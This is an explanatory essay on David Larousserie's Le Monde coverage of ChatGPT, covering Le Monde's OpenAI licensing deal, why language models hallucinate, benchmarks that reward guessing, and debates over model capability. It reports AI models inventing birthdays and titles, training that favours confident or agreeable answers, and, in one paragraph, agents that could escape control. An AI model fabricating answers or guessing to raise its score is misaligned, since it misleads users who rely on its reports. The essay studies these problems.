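# David Larousserie's reporting on ChatGPT and large language models in Le Monde

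## David Larousserie and Le Monde's science pages

David Larousserie is a French science journalist at *Le Monde*, one of the country's main national dailies. He writes for *Science & Médecine*, the paper's weekly supplement on research and health, where his signed work includes long pieces on physics and on how scientists publish and check their results. Larousserie, Six and Picard (2025) surveyed the state of artificial intelligence (AI) in a February issue of the supplement, and most of what can be established about his treatment of ChatGPT comes from that issue.

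ChatGPT, which the American company OpenAI released on 30 November 2022, is a conversational program that answers typed questions and requests in ordinary prose. Within seven weeks ChatGPT was on the front page of the daily *Aujourd'hui en France*, where *Ce qui se cache derrière ChatGPT* (Licata Caruso and Berrod, 2023) described a program that could hold a natural conversation and write poems, and that worried people as much as it fascinated them.

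ChatGPT runs on a large language model. The Université de Bordeaux's *Fonctionnement de ChatGPT* defines such models as deep artificial neural networks trained on immense collections of text. A neural network is a program with a very large number of numerical settings, which training adjusts little by little. A language model is trained to predict what comes next in a text, and it can then write by repeatedly predicting what comes next and adding it to the text.

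### How he explains a difficult subject

Larousserie had experience with difficult subjects before he wrote about large language models. He wrote the supplement's lead story in December 2021 on new paradoxes in quantum physics, the theory of matter and light at small scales (Larousserie, 2021), and another in October 2024 on gravitational waves, the distortions of space-time that Einstein predicted in 1916 and that were first detected in 2015 (Larousserie, 2024). The oldest of the three pieces, from October 2017, was part of an investigation of error and fraud in research that Le Monde ran jointly with the Swiss newspaper *Le Temps*. The French open archive HAL holds that whole issue under the title of an unrelated article about sweeteners, *Pour augmenter la sensation de sucré, il faut tuer l'amer* (Briand, 2017).

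Larousserie usually explains science by comparing it with something familiar. For the quantum paradoxes he used the Cheshire cat from *Alice in Wonderland*, whose smile remains after the cat has gone. He first tells the reader what the cat stands for, so that the physics makes sense without the comparison. Physicists work with particles, most often grains of light, which have a polarisation, the orientation of the electric field in the light wave. In 2013 theorists proposed that a particle could be separated from one of its own properties, as the cat is from its smile. A few months later an international team did this with neutrons, finding the neutrons in one corner of the laboratory and their polarisation in another. The method depends on measurements gentle enough to leave the particles almost undisturbed.

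In the same issue, Alexei Grinbaum, a physicist and philosopher at France's atomic energy commission, pointed out a drawback of the comparison. He told Larousserie in an interview that people should stop playing forever with Schrödinger's cat, which is alive and dead at once, and talk about what engineers can do with quantum effects. He worried that the public mixes up different mysteries, until someone is selling quantum medicine. Larousserie printed the objection next to his own lead story, even though that story repeatedly refers to cats.

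Larousserie uses plainer images for gravitational waves. Two black holes, each about thirty times as massive as the Sun, circle each other and merge in a fraction of a second, converting about three solar masses into energy. He describes the resulting black hole as vibrating like a large bell that has just been struck, and compares the shock spreading through space-time to the ripples from a pebble dropped in a calm pond. He gives the quantities alongside the images, which helps, since a pond alone gives no idea of how violent the event is.

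Larousserie explains the hardest idea in the 2017 investigation, the p-value, with a numerical example rather than an image. Many scientists use the p-value to decide whether a result counts as a discovery, and by convention it must be under 5%. His example, taken from David Colquhoun of University College London, is a medical test that has a 5% chance of declaring a healthy person ill. The share of positive results that are wrong can be much higher than 5%. Suppose that 100 people in 1,000 are ill and that the test catches 80 of them. It will also flag 5% of the 900 healthy people, which is 45. Of the 125 positive results, 45, or 36%, are therefore false.

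Larousserie gives the 36% but misstates the prevalence, the share of people who have the disease, as 90%. The calculation gives 36% only if the prevalence is 10%. With 90% of people ill, fewer than one positive result in a hundred would be false. The lesson still holds, but readers could not have reproduced the 36% from the printed figures.

### Whom he quotes, and how he states doubt

Nearly all the people he quotes are researchers, often the ones who did the work he is reporting on. Eliahu Cohen of Bar-Ilan University in Israel explains his own variant of the Cheshire cat experiment. Francesco Pannarale of Sapienza University in Rome remembers that the first gravitational-wave signal looked too perfect and that the team feared it was fake. His sources in 2017 included Elisabeth Bik, a microbiologist whose team checked more than 20,000 papers and found problems with the images in almost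 4%, and the two neuroscientists who run PubPeer, a website where scientists criticise published papers anonymously.

The doubt in his articles therefore tends to come from inside the field. Cyril Branciard, of the Institut Néel in France, had helped calculate a threshold for showing that the order of cause and effect in an experiment is really undefined, and he tells Larousserie that no experiment has yet passed it. I expect this habit to work well for physics, where rival teams check one another.

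 It would carry over less easily to a field where the people who know a system best work for the company that sells it.

Larousserie also expresses doubt in his own voice. After describing a 2017 experiment in Vienna in which nobody could tell which of two events came first, he adds that physicists still argue over the interpretation and that some doubt the experiment shows what its defenders claim. His gravitational-wave article is slightly less consistent. In the introduction, he gives the number of waves detected so far as about 250, without qualification. He explains only later that 90 came from the first three observing campaigns and that nearly 160 are "candidates" from the fourth, which the physicists expected to confirm in the summer of 2025. He thought few of them would be ruled out.

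Two passages come close to his later subject, AI. In one, Larousserie reports that gravitational-wave teams had begun to use machine learning, the technique behind language models, in which a program learns patterns from data. Analyses that once took hours now took seconds. He immediately adds a reservation from Eric Chassande-Mottin, of the French research agency CNRS, who said astrophysicists still needed convincing because the new methods were "a bit obscure" compared with the proven ones. The other passage is from the Grinbaum interview, published almost exactly a year before ChatGPT's release. Grinbaum said that quantum researchers were making very large promises, some of them exaggerated, and that society would one day ask them to account for it.

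### The agreement between Le Monde and OpenAI

In March 2024 Le Monde, Larousserie's employer, announced a multi-year agreement with OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. It was the first between a French news organisation and a major AI company. The agreement allows OpenAI to train its models on the paper's articles and to draw on them for ChatGPT's answers, but it excludes photographs and news-agency copy.

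In return, Le Monde receives what it called a significant source of additional revenue over several years. Part of this comes under "neighbouring rights", the legal right of press publishers to payment when online platforms reuse their work. The paper's teams can also build their own tools with OpenAI's technology. When ChatGPT relies on Le Monde articles, it must show their titles with a logo and a link. OpenAI's *Global news partnerships* confirms that the articles are used for training and for summaries with attribution. Verdict's *OpenAI partners with Le Monde and Prisa Media for news content* notes that neither side disclosed the price.

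Le Monde had been more defensive in 2023, when it barred AI companies from training on its sites without its consent and added rules to its ethics charter that forbid using generative AI to produce editorial content from nothing. The 2024 announcement still lists the plundering of articles and the mass production of false information among the dangers. Management argued that signing a first contract would make it harder for other AI companies to refuse to negotiate.

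Le Monde promised that the agreement would "in no way hinder our journalists' freedom to investigate" the AI industry in general and OpenAI in particular, and that the paper would step up its reporting on the subject over the following months.

The Le Monde journalists who cover AI companies have a small personal stake in the newspaper's contracts with them, which is the best reason for Larousserie's readers to know about those contracts. *Le Monde CEO urges publishers to sign AI partnerships to stay competitive* (Brooker, 2026) reported in April 2026 that the newspaper shares 25% of its AI licensing revenue with its staff journalists as a yearly bonus. By then it had also signed with the AI search company Perplexity, in May 2025, and with Meta, the owner of Facebook, that December. Brooker does not say when the bonus began, so it is unclear whether anyone was receiving it when the AI survey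 came out in February 2025.

There is also a less direct interest, because a Le Monde science journalist who explains why ChatGPT invents things is explaining a weakness in a product that his own newspaper helps to supply. Le Monde presented its articles as a way to make ChatGPT's answers reliable, and its logo appears beside some of those answers. The announcement describes ChatGPT as an answer engine that uses "established facts or comments" from a limited number of references. By contrast, L'Humanité (2023), in a page produced with the French Academy of Sciences, told readers that ChatGPT is designed to give a probable answer, not necessarily a correct one. Caubert, Henry and Leromain (2024) wrote in *Comment citer une IA ?* that its purpose is to create text, not to provide information.

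Louis Dreyfus, Le Monde's chief executive, told Brooker that he had found no drawbacks so far, and that articles shown in ChatGPT turn readers into paying subscribers twenty times as often as the same articles on Facebook. In the Columbia Journalism Review's *A battle over donations in French journalism*, he disputes the idea that turning down such contracts would make a newspaper more independent. Some smaller independent outlets in France disagree, and fear dependence on the platforms. The contracts are confidential, so outsiders cannot check the terms.

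No evidence has emerged that the agreement changed Larousserie's coverage, and the available evidence mildly suggests that it didn't. Eleven months after the signing, Larousserie and colleagues wrote that people wrongly described OpenAI's o1 model as able to reason, and reported that Sora, the company's video generator, had rarely produced usable shots when Le Monde tested it. A newspaper trying to please its partner would probably have softened both remarks. But I think this supports only a weak conclusion, because it is one article, with no earlier AI article of his to compare it with, and commercial pressure can also stop journalists from proposing stories.

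### Which of his articles on AI are available

Two of Larousserie's articles on AI are openly available, both from the supplement of 5 February 2025. He wrote the survey with Nicolas Six, with a contribution from Alexandre Picard, and it is impossible to tell which of the three wrote a given sentence. He alone wrote the shorter companion piece on AI in scientific research, which is signed "D. L.", the initials he also uses for interviews and sidebars in the earlier issues.

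That leaves a gap of 26 months, from the release of ChatGPT at the end of November 2022 to the beginning of February 2025. No article by him on language models has turned up from that period, when French readers were first encountering them, or from after February 2025, though he may well have written some. The open copies come from the websites of research institutions, apparently because their scientists appear in the issues. The Swiss university EPFL hosts the AI supplement, in which Larousserie quotes its physicist Lenka Zdeborova, and Bar-Ilan hosts the one with Eliahu Cohen. An article about ChatGPT that quoted no scientist from such an institution would have been less likely to end up free online.

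## How language models write and why they make things up

Larousserie and colleagues spend only a few sentences of their February 2025 survey on how a language model works. They define a token as a subdivision of a word and describe training as predicting the next word in sentences. They explain that producing an answer has traditionally meant activating the model's billions of parameters, the numerical settings that stay frozen after training. All of this is right. They also report that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, which has more than 671 billion parameters, on 14.8 trillion tokens.

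They say much less about errors. In their introduction they ask how to limit the mistakes these tools make, but they don't explain where the mistakes come from. They never use the word "hallucination", the usual name for a false or invented statement that a model presents as true. The only cause of a bad answer they name is Chinese censorship, which left deliberate gaps in the knowledge of DeepSeek's model. They do report that models still make many mistakes with images, and that a model trained on videos of falling objects produces pictures that become absurd after a few seconds.

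Part of the reason may be that nobody had a full explanation. In the companion piece that Larousserie wrote alone, the physicist Lenka Zdeborova compares neural networks to the steam engine, which worked before anyone had the thermodynamics to describe it. When the magazine Nota (2023) asked the computer scientist François Fleuret to explain ChatGPT, including why it so often produced nonsense, he began by warning readers not to assume that specialists had the answers. Still, researchers knew a good deal by early 2025, and a reader could finish the survey without learning why a model would invent a date of birth.

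### From tokens to sentences

Text is harder to use in machine learning than tables of numbers, because texts vary in length and words are not continuous quantities (Guigue, 2025, *Les modèles de langue*). Developers therefore split text into tokens from a fixed list. Exo7's *ChatGPT*, part of a French mathematics course, uses a list of 50,257 tokens. A common word is often a single token, while a rarer one is split into several. For example, DEEPSEEK can become D, EEP, SEE and K.

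The network calculates a probability for every token on the list, given all the text so far. The program picks one token, for example from the ten most likely, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. CNRS News' *Bigscience* (2022) described models as linking together the terms most likely to follow one another. This is nearly right, but programs often choose with some randomness, so the same question can get different answers. In an interview with Renaissance Numérique (2026), Clément Bénesse said that models had improved in various ways since GPT-3 but still worked within the same paradigm.

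The probability of a whole sentence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each calculated from the tokens before it:

P(w₁, w₂, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

The vertical bar means "given". Suppose a user asks in which month some little-known person was born, and the reply is "In May.", which is three tokens if the full stop counts as one. Using invented numbers, suppose that, given the question, "In" has a probability of 0.6, "May" has a probability of 0.1 after "In", and the full stop has a probability of 0.9 after "In May". The reply then has a probability of 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.054, or 5.4%. If "June" had a probability of 0.09 after "In", and the full stop again had 0.9, the probability of "In June." would be about 4.9%. Both replies are fluent, but at most one is true, and the calculation does not indicate which.

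### How human ratings make an assistant

Researchers call a network with only this training a base model. Given a question, a base model may well continue with more questions, because lists of questions are common in the text it learned from. Developers turn it into an assistant in a second stage, called post-training. People rate or compare several answers to the same request, and developers use these judgments to train another network, the reward model, to score any answer. They then adjust the language model to make high-scoring answers more probable. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. The model still writes one token at a time, but the probability of each token has changed.

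Larousserie and colleagues mention reinforcement learning and rewards, but only as a way to teach models such as OpenAI's o1 to work through a problem in steps. They leave out the human ratings used in training, which do much to explain why ChatGPT behaves like an assistant and why it has some of its faults.

This training has mixed effects on accuracy. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, cite evidence that it reduces common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. But *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that raters often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one, so a plausible fabrication can earn more reward than an admission of ignorance. Raters also prefer answers that agree with them, according to research reviewed in *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026). L'Humanité remarked in 2023 that ChatGPT readily admitted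 its mistakes and apologised. The same training may explain this, since an apology can please a rater even if the first answer was right.

### What counts as a hallucination

*Hallucination d'IA*, an entry in the terminology database of Quebec's language office (OQLF), defines a hallucination as incorrect, inappropriate or fictitious content that a generative AI presents as fact. Kalai and colleagues define the term more narrowly, as plausible falsehoods, and point out that these have little in common with what a hallucinating person experiences.

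A model makes a factual error when it gets something wrong about the world, such as the date of a battle. Its answer is unfaithful when it departs from the user's request or from a text the user supplied, as when a summary contains a claim missing from the original. Researchers often call factual errors extrinsic and unfaithful answers intrinsic. Larousserie's 2017 article on p-values mistakenly gave the prevalence of an illness as 90% instead of 10%. A summary that repeated the 90% would be faithful to the article but factually wrong. If the summary silently corrected the figure, it would be unfaithful, so anyone who measures hallucination has to decide which of these summaries to mark down.

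### Why a trained model invents facts

The Quebec entry attributes made-up answers to gaps in the training data and ambiguous requests. Kalai and colleagues show that a base model would make errors even if its training text contained none.

They also reject the popular explanation that errors come from writing one word at a time. Human speakers also produce one word at a time, and the proof applies to any model that developers fit to the patterns of a body of text, whether or not it predicts the next word. The explanation is appealing because, in the birthday example, once the program has chosen "In", a month will almost certainly follow, even if the model has no information about the person.

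The proof compares writing with an easier task, sorting statements into valid and erroneous ones. Half of the statements to sort come from the training text, which Kalai and colleagues assume to be correct, and half are random errors. Any language model can do this sorting: count a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold. A model that almost never wrote errors would therefore be good at sorting too, and where nobody could sort the statements, the model must sometimes write false ones. In symbols:

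error rate ≥ 2 × (sorting error rate) − (number of valid statements ÷ number of erroneous ones) − δ

The last term, δ, is the gap between how often the model writes statements above the threshold and how often they occur in the training text. It measures calibration. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain. Ordinary pretraining pushes δ towards zero. The middle term is also tiny for birthdays, since each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. If the training text holds no clue to a set of birthdays, the sorting error rate is close to 50%, the same as tossing a coin, and the model will be wrong nearly every time it writes one.

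Some facts appear only once in the training text, perhaps in an obituary. Kalai and colleagues use Alan Turing's idea that the share of observations seen exactly once in a sample is a good estimate of the chance that the next observation will be new. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Einstein's birthday appears many times, and large models seldom get it wrong.

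A model can also be a poor fit for the task. The trigram models of the 1980s and 1990s predicted each word from the previous two. After "She lost it and was completely out of", such a model uses only "out of" to predict the next word, so it can't determine whether "her mind" or "his mind" should follow. If both kinds of sentence are equally common, it will be wrong at least half the time.

Tokens cause a newer version of this problem. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3. The right answer is 1, but the model receives the word in chunks rather than letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its working before answering, spelled the word letter by letter and got it right.

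The supplement explains this remedy well, using the example of counting the keystrokes needed to type every number from 1 to 500. A model that works in steps counts 9 one-digit numbers, 90 two-digit numbers and 401 three-digit numbers, then adds 9 + 180 + 1,203 to get 1,392. The arithmetic is correct, and the example shows clearly how intermediate steps improve an answer. But Larousserie and colleagues present the technique as a way to keep improving performance, and they don't connect it with their opening question about errors. It also wouldn't help with a birthday the model never learned, because intermediate steps can't supply the missing date.

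Researchers disagree on whether hallucination is inevitable. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* describes a 2024 proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can be free of it on every possible input. Kalai and colleagues answer that anyone could build a system that never hallucinates by giving it a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and having it say "I don't know" to everything else. The two claims are compatible because Xu and colleagues count any mismatch with the correct answer as a hallucination, so declining to answer would presumably count as one. For someone using ChatGPT, though, "I don't know" is much better than an invented date.

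### How grading rewards guessing

Post-training ought to make "I don't know" more common, but Kalai and colleagues, most of whom work at OpenAI, argue that the field's standard tests encourage guessing. Nearly all give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else. A guess with a 10% chance of being right then scores 0.1 on average, while "I don't know" scores 0, so guessing always has the higher expected score. If tests deducted one point for a wrong answer, the same guess would score 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 on average, and the model would do better to abstain.

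The difference adds up over a whole test. Suppose two models can each reliably answer 70 out of 100 questions. On the other 30, the first responds "I don't know", while the second guesses and gets 3 right. Under the usual grading, the second model scores higher, 73 to 70, despite giving 27 wrong answers. If each wrong answer loses a point, the second model's score drops to 46 and the first model's stays at 70.

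Kalai and colleagues checked ten prominent tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception, WildBench, gives partial credit but may still score "I don't know" below a passable answer with invented content. The researchers propose that each question state a confidence threshold t, with a penalty of t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. Answering then raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above t. At t = 0.5 the penalty is 1 point, and at t = 0.9 it is 9. (For t = 0.75 the paper gives a penalty of 2, but its formula gives 3.) They want these thresholds and penalties added to the tests that developers already compete on, because a separate test for hallucination would have too little influence.

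This argument about incentives doesn't establish how much hallucination the grading causes. It is also convenient for OpenAI, because it spreads the blame over tests that the whole field uses. But the arithmetic is hard to dispute, and *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* also concludes that current tests favour guessing. It adds that developers often use one language model to grade another, which makes the problem worse.

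The proposal also depends on whether a model's probabilities can separate likely answers from unlikely ones. Kadavath and colleagues, cited in *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)*, found that larger models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions, but *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* finds that models systematically overestimate their chance of being correct. OpenAI's results for GPT-4, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, may explain the difference. The model was well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. The first stage of training seems to leave the model with useful information about uncertainty, which the second stage can damage.

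### Hallucination, bullshit or error

Three academics argue for replacing the word "hallucination" with "bullshit", according to Pieuvre, a Canadian news site. They say "hallucination" suggests an illness, a lapse in something that normally perceives the world correctly, whereas ChatGPT is behaving exactly as its makers designed it to when it gives Mars a population of 2.5 billion. They think the choice of word matters because part of the public already takes chatbot output for reliable information, politicians will have to regulate the technology, and vocabulary that makes the program sound human encourages misplaced trust.

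They are right that the same process produces both true and false answers. But "bullshit" makes the program sound human too. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt used the word for what people say when they don't care whether it's true, and a program can't have that attitude any more than it can see visions. The word also exaggerates, because a model's probabilities carry some information about which answers are correct, and developers use post-training to make falsehoods rarer. "Exactly as designed" fits a base model better than an assistant whose developers have spent years trying to correct it.

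The INSPÉ de Lorraine, a teacher-training institute in eastern France, recommends the term "factual errors" in its teaching slides. The term avoids psychological language, but it doesn't cover a summary that misrepresents its source using only true statements. Larousserie and colleagues write "errors", which is accurate and neutral, but readers get no warning that these errors appear in the same assured prose as the correct answers.

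### How often models are wrong

In tests from May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in autumn. They also asked GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout, without web search, for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation. Each gave a different title, and none had the right title or year.

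That is an error rate of 100%, but it can't reasonably be applied to language models in general. The same models would probably have done well on Einstein's dissertation. With web search they might have found Kalai's, although Kalai and colleagues say their analysis also covers models that search. The models tested are also old now, so the results don't show how often those in use in late 2026 make errors.

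Even on a single test, the error rate depends on whether the tester divides by the number of questions asked or the number answered. A model that answers 50 out of 100 questions and gets 10 wrong has an error rate of 10% by the first method and 20% by the second. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* instead proposes a scale for assessing how reliable a model seems to users, but a well-written invention could seem very reliable.

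The supplement gives no hallucination rate. Larousserie and colleagues report that the best score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, rose from 48.9% in 2020 to more than 88% by early 2025. The remaining 12% isn't the share of ChatGPT's answers that are false, though readers could mistake it for that. MMLU offers four possible answers to each question, so a blind guess is right a quarter of the time, whereas someone asking ChatGPT for a birthday gives it no list to choose from. The score also counts only right answers. The same is true of its successor, MMLU-Pro, one of the nine tests that give no credit for "I don't know". A model's MMLU score could therefore rise every year even if the model still invented an answer whenever it didn't know one.

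## Capability, hype and the prospect of a superior intelligence

The MMLU scores come near the start of the February 2025 survey, which ran under a front-page headline about how far artificial intelligence will go. Larousserie and colleagues had two pieces of news to explain. OpenAI had just announced that it and its partners would invest 500 billion dollars over five years in computing infrastructure, and DeepSeek had then released a model that performed about as well for less money. An AI summit was also about to take place in Paris, on 10 and 11 February. The journalists describe their survey as "necessarily provisional and partial".

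Larousserie's reporting raises the question of whether improving current methods will be enough to produce a "superior intelligence" or whether that will take a breakthrough. The term is never defined. The closest thing to a definition is a list of abilities that, according to Yann Le Cun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, language models won't provide: abstraction, planning, inventing new solutions, and representing the physical world and its laws.

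### Bigger models

The best MMLU score was about 60% in 2022, 74.1% at the end of that year, 86.4% less than six months later and just over 88% by early 2025. Larousserie and colleagues call this progress constant, but by their figures it nearly stopped: the score rose 12 points in under six months, then about two in nearly two years. The slowdown is probably due more to the test than to the models, since a model that already gets most of the questions right has little left to gain.

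The scores reflected growth in the models' size. In 2020 and 2022, teams at OpenAI and DeepMind had linked a model's performance to its size and the amount of its training data. The journalists say that models double in size about every six months, which would make them about a thousand times larger after five years. DeepSeek's V3 was also very large, but it took less computing power to develop. In the journalists' own opinion, DeepSeek's example puts the industry's "insane" investments in perspective.

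The main critic of this race in the articles is Gaël Varoquaux of Inria, the French computer science institute. He accepts that larger models perform better, but doubts they are useful for many practical tasks. In a September 2024 article, he and two co-authors noted that in fields such as medical imaging, the gains from size level off and other methods are often better. The survey's example is ModernBERT, an update of an old Google model, which has under 500 million parameters and is very good at finding information in texts. Varoquaux also complains that the race draws researchers away from questions of cause and effect, which are very important in medicine.

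The survey gives reasons to expect both a slowdown and further growth. The research group Epoch AI estimated that developers could run out of text to train on between 2026 and 2032. But engineers were also learning to make models more efficient. DeepSeek, for example, made models up to 440 times smaller through distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a large one.

### Whether the models reason

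The survey describes OpenAI's o1, announced in September 2024, as a paradigm shift. Earlier models improved mainly through training, but o1 also performed better when it spent longer writing out its steps before answering. The journalists object to the word "reason" but report that o1 beat ordinary models on some complex problems that require logic.

Le Cun and François Chollet, a French engineer formerly at Google, were not persuaded. "Don't work on LLMs!" Le Cun told an audience in Geneva in October 2024, predicting that the fashion would pass within five years. Chollet had said two months earlier that the field needed new ideas and that these wouldn't come from people working on language models. He had designed ARC-AGI, a test of abstraction made of geometric puzzles, on which people can score over 95%. According to the survey, o1 scores between 20% and 30%, and DeepSeek 15%.

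The next paragraph weakens this evidence by reporting that in December 2024 OpenAI demonstrated a newer model, o3, which scored up to 88%. The organisers of the test called this an important and surprising step and announced harder puzzles. So o3 had largely overcome one of the survey's clearest limits before the survey appeared, and the journalists deserve credit for printing both scores.

Le Cun and Chollet disagree about what should come next. Chollet wants to combine existing models with systems that search through possible programs for one that solves the problem. Le Cun wants a network to learn a model of the world from video. Training networks to produce realistic images of falling objects has worked badly, so he proposes that the network learn an abstract representation that only the machine can use.

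According to the survey, debate is raging over how far growth can continue, but no named scientist in it argues that language models could lead to a superior intelligence. The only support it offers for that view is test scores and company announcements. The choice of sources also supports the worry that independent experts are harder to find in AI than in physics. Of the six people quoted by name, only Varoquaux is identified as a researcher at a public institution. Two work for the French AI company LightOn, and the others are Le Cun, Chollet and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia. The quotations from Le Cun, Chollet and Huang come from talks and an interview with an influencer, so the survey doesn't show anyone from Le Monde questioning them.

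### Agents, images and robots

The second half of the survey covers possible uses of these models. One is as agents, programs that plan and carry out several tasks on their own, such as finding a train and buying the ticket. Laurent Daudet, LightOn's president, says that using agents to write software would be like talking to a team of engineers. The survey notes that his company had just begun selling agents.

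This part contains the survey's only account of how a superior intelligence might arise. Some people, whom the journalists don't name, imagine agents that write their own AI programs and so speed up the creation of a "general superior intelligence". The nearest example is the Virtual Lab, a Stanford project in which a "lab head" agent directed other agents acting as a computer scientist, a chemist and a critic in a search for molecules that work against variants of the Covid-19 virus. The journalists point out that the article describing the project had not been peer-reviewed.

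They also connect autonomy with danger, because an agent that acts on the web or deals with other machines could escape control. They cite the international report on AI safety chaired by Yoshua Bengio, published a week earlier, which found that recent advances such as o1 had strengthened such concerns. They give the subject one paragraph, although the survey's introduction had promised more.

Their evidence on images and sound comes partly from Le Monde's own tests. Spoken conversation already worked well. Vision was much weaker, with high error rates in most uses, such as reading a chart or suggesting a meal from a photo of the fridge. Songs from Suno's music generator were good enough to worry artists, though they often ignored the request. (The text calls Suno a video tool by mistake.)

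Robots had the furthest to go. Researchers hoped that a robot could one day obey an instruction such as "Grab the keyboard to the right of the box of tissues" without special programming. It would need an intuitive understanding of gravity, how materials bend, and the fact that objects still exist when out of sight. Le Cun said in January 2024 that a cat understood the physical world far better than the best AI. Huang suggested combining a few real demonstrations with thousands of simulated ones, because glasses come in too many shapes and sizes for a robot to learn about each from film. The survey ends with some scientists' view that a robot should learn as a person does, through a body and senses.

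### What researchers said about ChatGPT in 2023

French-speaking researchers had argued over many of the same limits in ChatGPT's first year. There is no sign that Larousserie shared their views. In June 2023 L'Humanité, on its page with the Academy of Sciences, called ChatGPT a giant step beyond earlier chatbots. That November, Malik Ghallab, of a CNRS laboratory in Toulouse, gave a talk on the abilities and limits of large language models, and summarised it in *GPT et les grands modèles du langage en Intelligence Artificielle*.

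In January, François Fleuret (2023) of the University of Geneva wrote in *Il faut qu’on parle de ChatGPT* that the program improvised one word after another with no plan, and that its true statements were only a side effect of imitation. He nonetheless expected it to automate a large number of white-collar jobs. By the summer he had withdrawn the claim about planning. He told Nota that his own experiments showed that such a program anticipates later words when it calculates the next one.

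Fleuret also tested reasoning with invented words, so that the program couldn't have seen the answer before. He told ChatGPT that bruixes hunt blozufs, and that flurbs are bigger than bruixes and can kill them when angry. Then he asked why blozufs stay near herds of flurbs. ChatGPT suggested that the flurbs protected them. Fleuret thought such answers made it hard to say that the program had no ability to reason. One example can't settle whether it could reason, but it is better evidence than a correct answer to a familiar puzzle, which the program might have memorised.

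He also said he would not be surprised if, within about two years, ChatGPT could find information on the web and cite its source. Teaching humanity things it didn't know seemed to him "more complicated".

### Which limits fell

Fleuret's second prediction concerned the ability to invent new solutions, which Le Cun later said language models lack. AI systems now do this in mathematics.

Language models improved quickly at mathematics. The mathematician Amaury Hayat recalls in his slides that they gave "terrible answers" in 2022 and 2023 when asked to prove even a small lemma, a minor result used in a larger proof. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) recounts that in July 2025 several models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Those problems had known answers. Hayat's team also tested OpenAI's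 GPT-5 on lemmas from the latest research papers, which it was less likely to have seen already, and accepted only 12.3% of its proofs. In February 2026, the Fields medallist Martin Hairer was still discussing the limits of AI in proving original results, according to EPFL's *Prof. M. Hairer on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematical Research*.

In September 2026, an OpenAI model produced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids. In October the company posted more than 700 manuscripts on hundreds of problems. On 20 November Anthropic published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a question about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. Peyré (2026), in *Le Jour où… « L'IA a fait des maths mieux que moi »*, lists all three and admits that AI can now find proofs he would have missed. Ten days after the Riemann proof was published, Gastineau (2026),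 in *Maths et IA*, reported on the quarrels these results caused among mathematicians. He opened with a scene set in June 2035, in which the Riemann hypothesis has just been settled.

Scores on FrontierMath, a test run by Epoch AI, rose just as quickly. QbitAI (2026), in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, reported that the best score on the test's hardest tier went from about 5% in July 2025 to 97.6% in September 2026. MMLU scores had not shown this room for improvement. Even specialists were surprised. Le Figaro titled its interview with Hayat and François Charton "Nobody had imagined that it would go this fast", according to CERMICS's *Amaury Hayat and François Charton were interviewed in Le Figaro*.

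Peyré credits these advances to reasoning models, the kind o1 introduced. This makes the survey's objection to the word "reason" look less important than it did in 2025. In an interview with his Bordeaux laboratory, LaBRI (2026), the computer scientist Laurent Simon says that AI is at least partly intelligent, provided that intelligence doesn't have to be human. He also rejects calling language models "statistical parrots", because they are trained to handle sentences they have never seen.

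One of Larousserie's own remarks has also dated. In the companion piece, he stressed that scientific advances with AI came from a much wider range of tools than ChatGPT, often built on scientific databases and known laws of nature, and not from typing in a request as a teenager might for a maths exercise. This was a helpful correction in February 2025, and his mathematical examples, AlphaGeometry and AlphaProof, supported it. But according to Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) in *New Math from OpenAI*, OpenAI produced its October 2026 manuscripts by giving an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt.

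Whether Le Cun was wrong depends partly on what counts as a language model. Someone could call the step-by-step training of reasoning models the new idea he was asking for. But the survey presents o1 as a language model, and by that standard his claim about inventing solutions has proved wrong. His forecast that the fashion would pass runs until October 2029. A speaker at a meeting of the French parliament's science office, recorded by the Assemblée nationale, made a similar forecast, saying members needed to understand how world models would overtake or even replace language models.

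The evidence on whether language models represent the world is less clear. An essay in La Vie des idées (2026) describes a model trained only on written records of chess games. Some of its artificial neurons respond to whether a piece stands on a particular square, which researchers confirmed by intervening on those neurons. So a network can form an internal representation of something from text alone. But a chessboard has 64 squares and fixed rules, and a robot holding a glass would have to represent much more than that.

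Success in mathematics is little evidence that models have overcome the other limits described in the survey. A proof requires no eyesight or touch, so it doesn't show that a model can read a chart, keep a video coherent or pick up a keyboard. It also doesn't show that models have stopped inventing facts. A computer can check a formal proof line by line, but there is no such check for a stranger's date of birth. Agence Science-Presse's *L’IA est excellente en mathématiques, mais ailleurs?* (2026) concludes from the autumn's results that people still understand very little about what AI will be able to do.

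Varoquaux's criticism holds up better than Le Cun's because it was about usefulness. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis doesn't make a huge model the best choice for reading medical scans. In the later *AI posts*, Varoquaux calls the disproof of an 80-year-old conjecture a feat and asks how much of this mathematical genius is plagiarism. Some researchers recognise their own unfinished work in the results, work they had explored with the same tools.

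### Whether his framing changed

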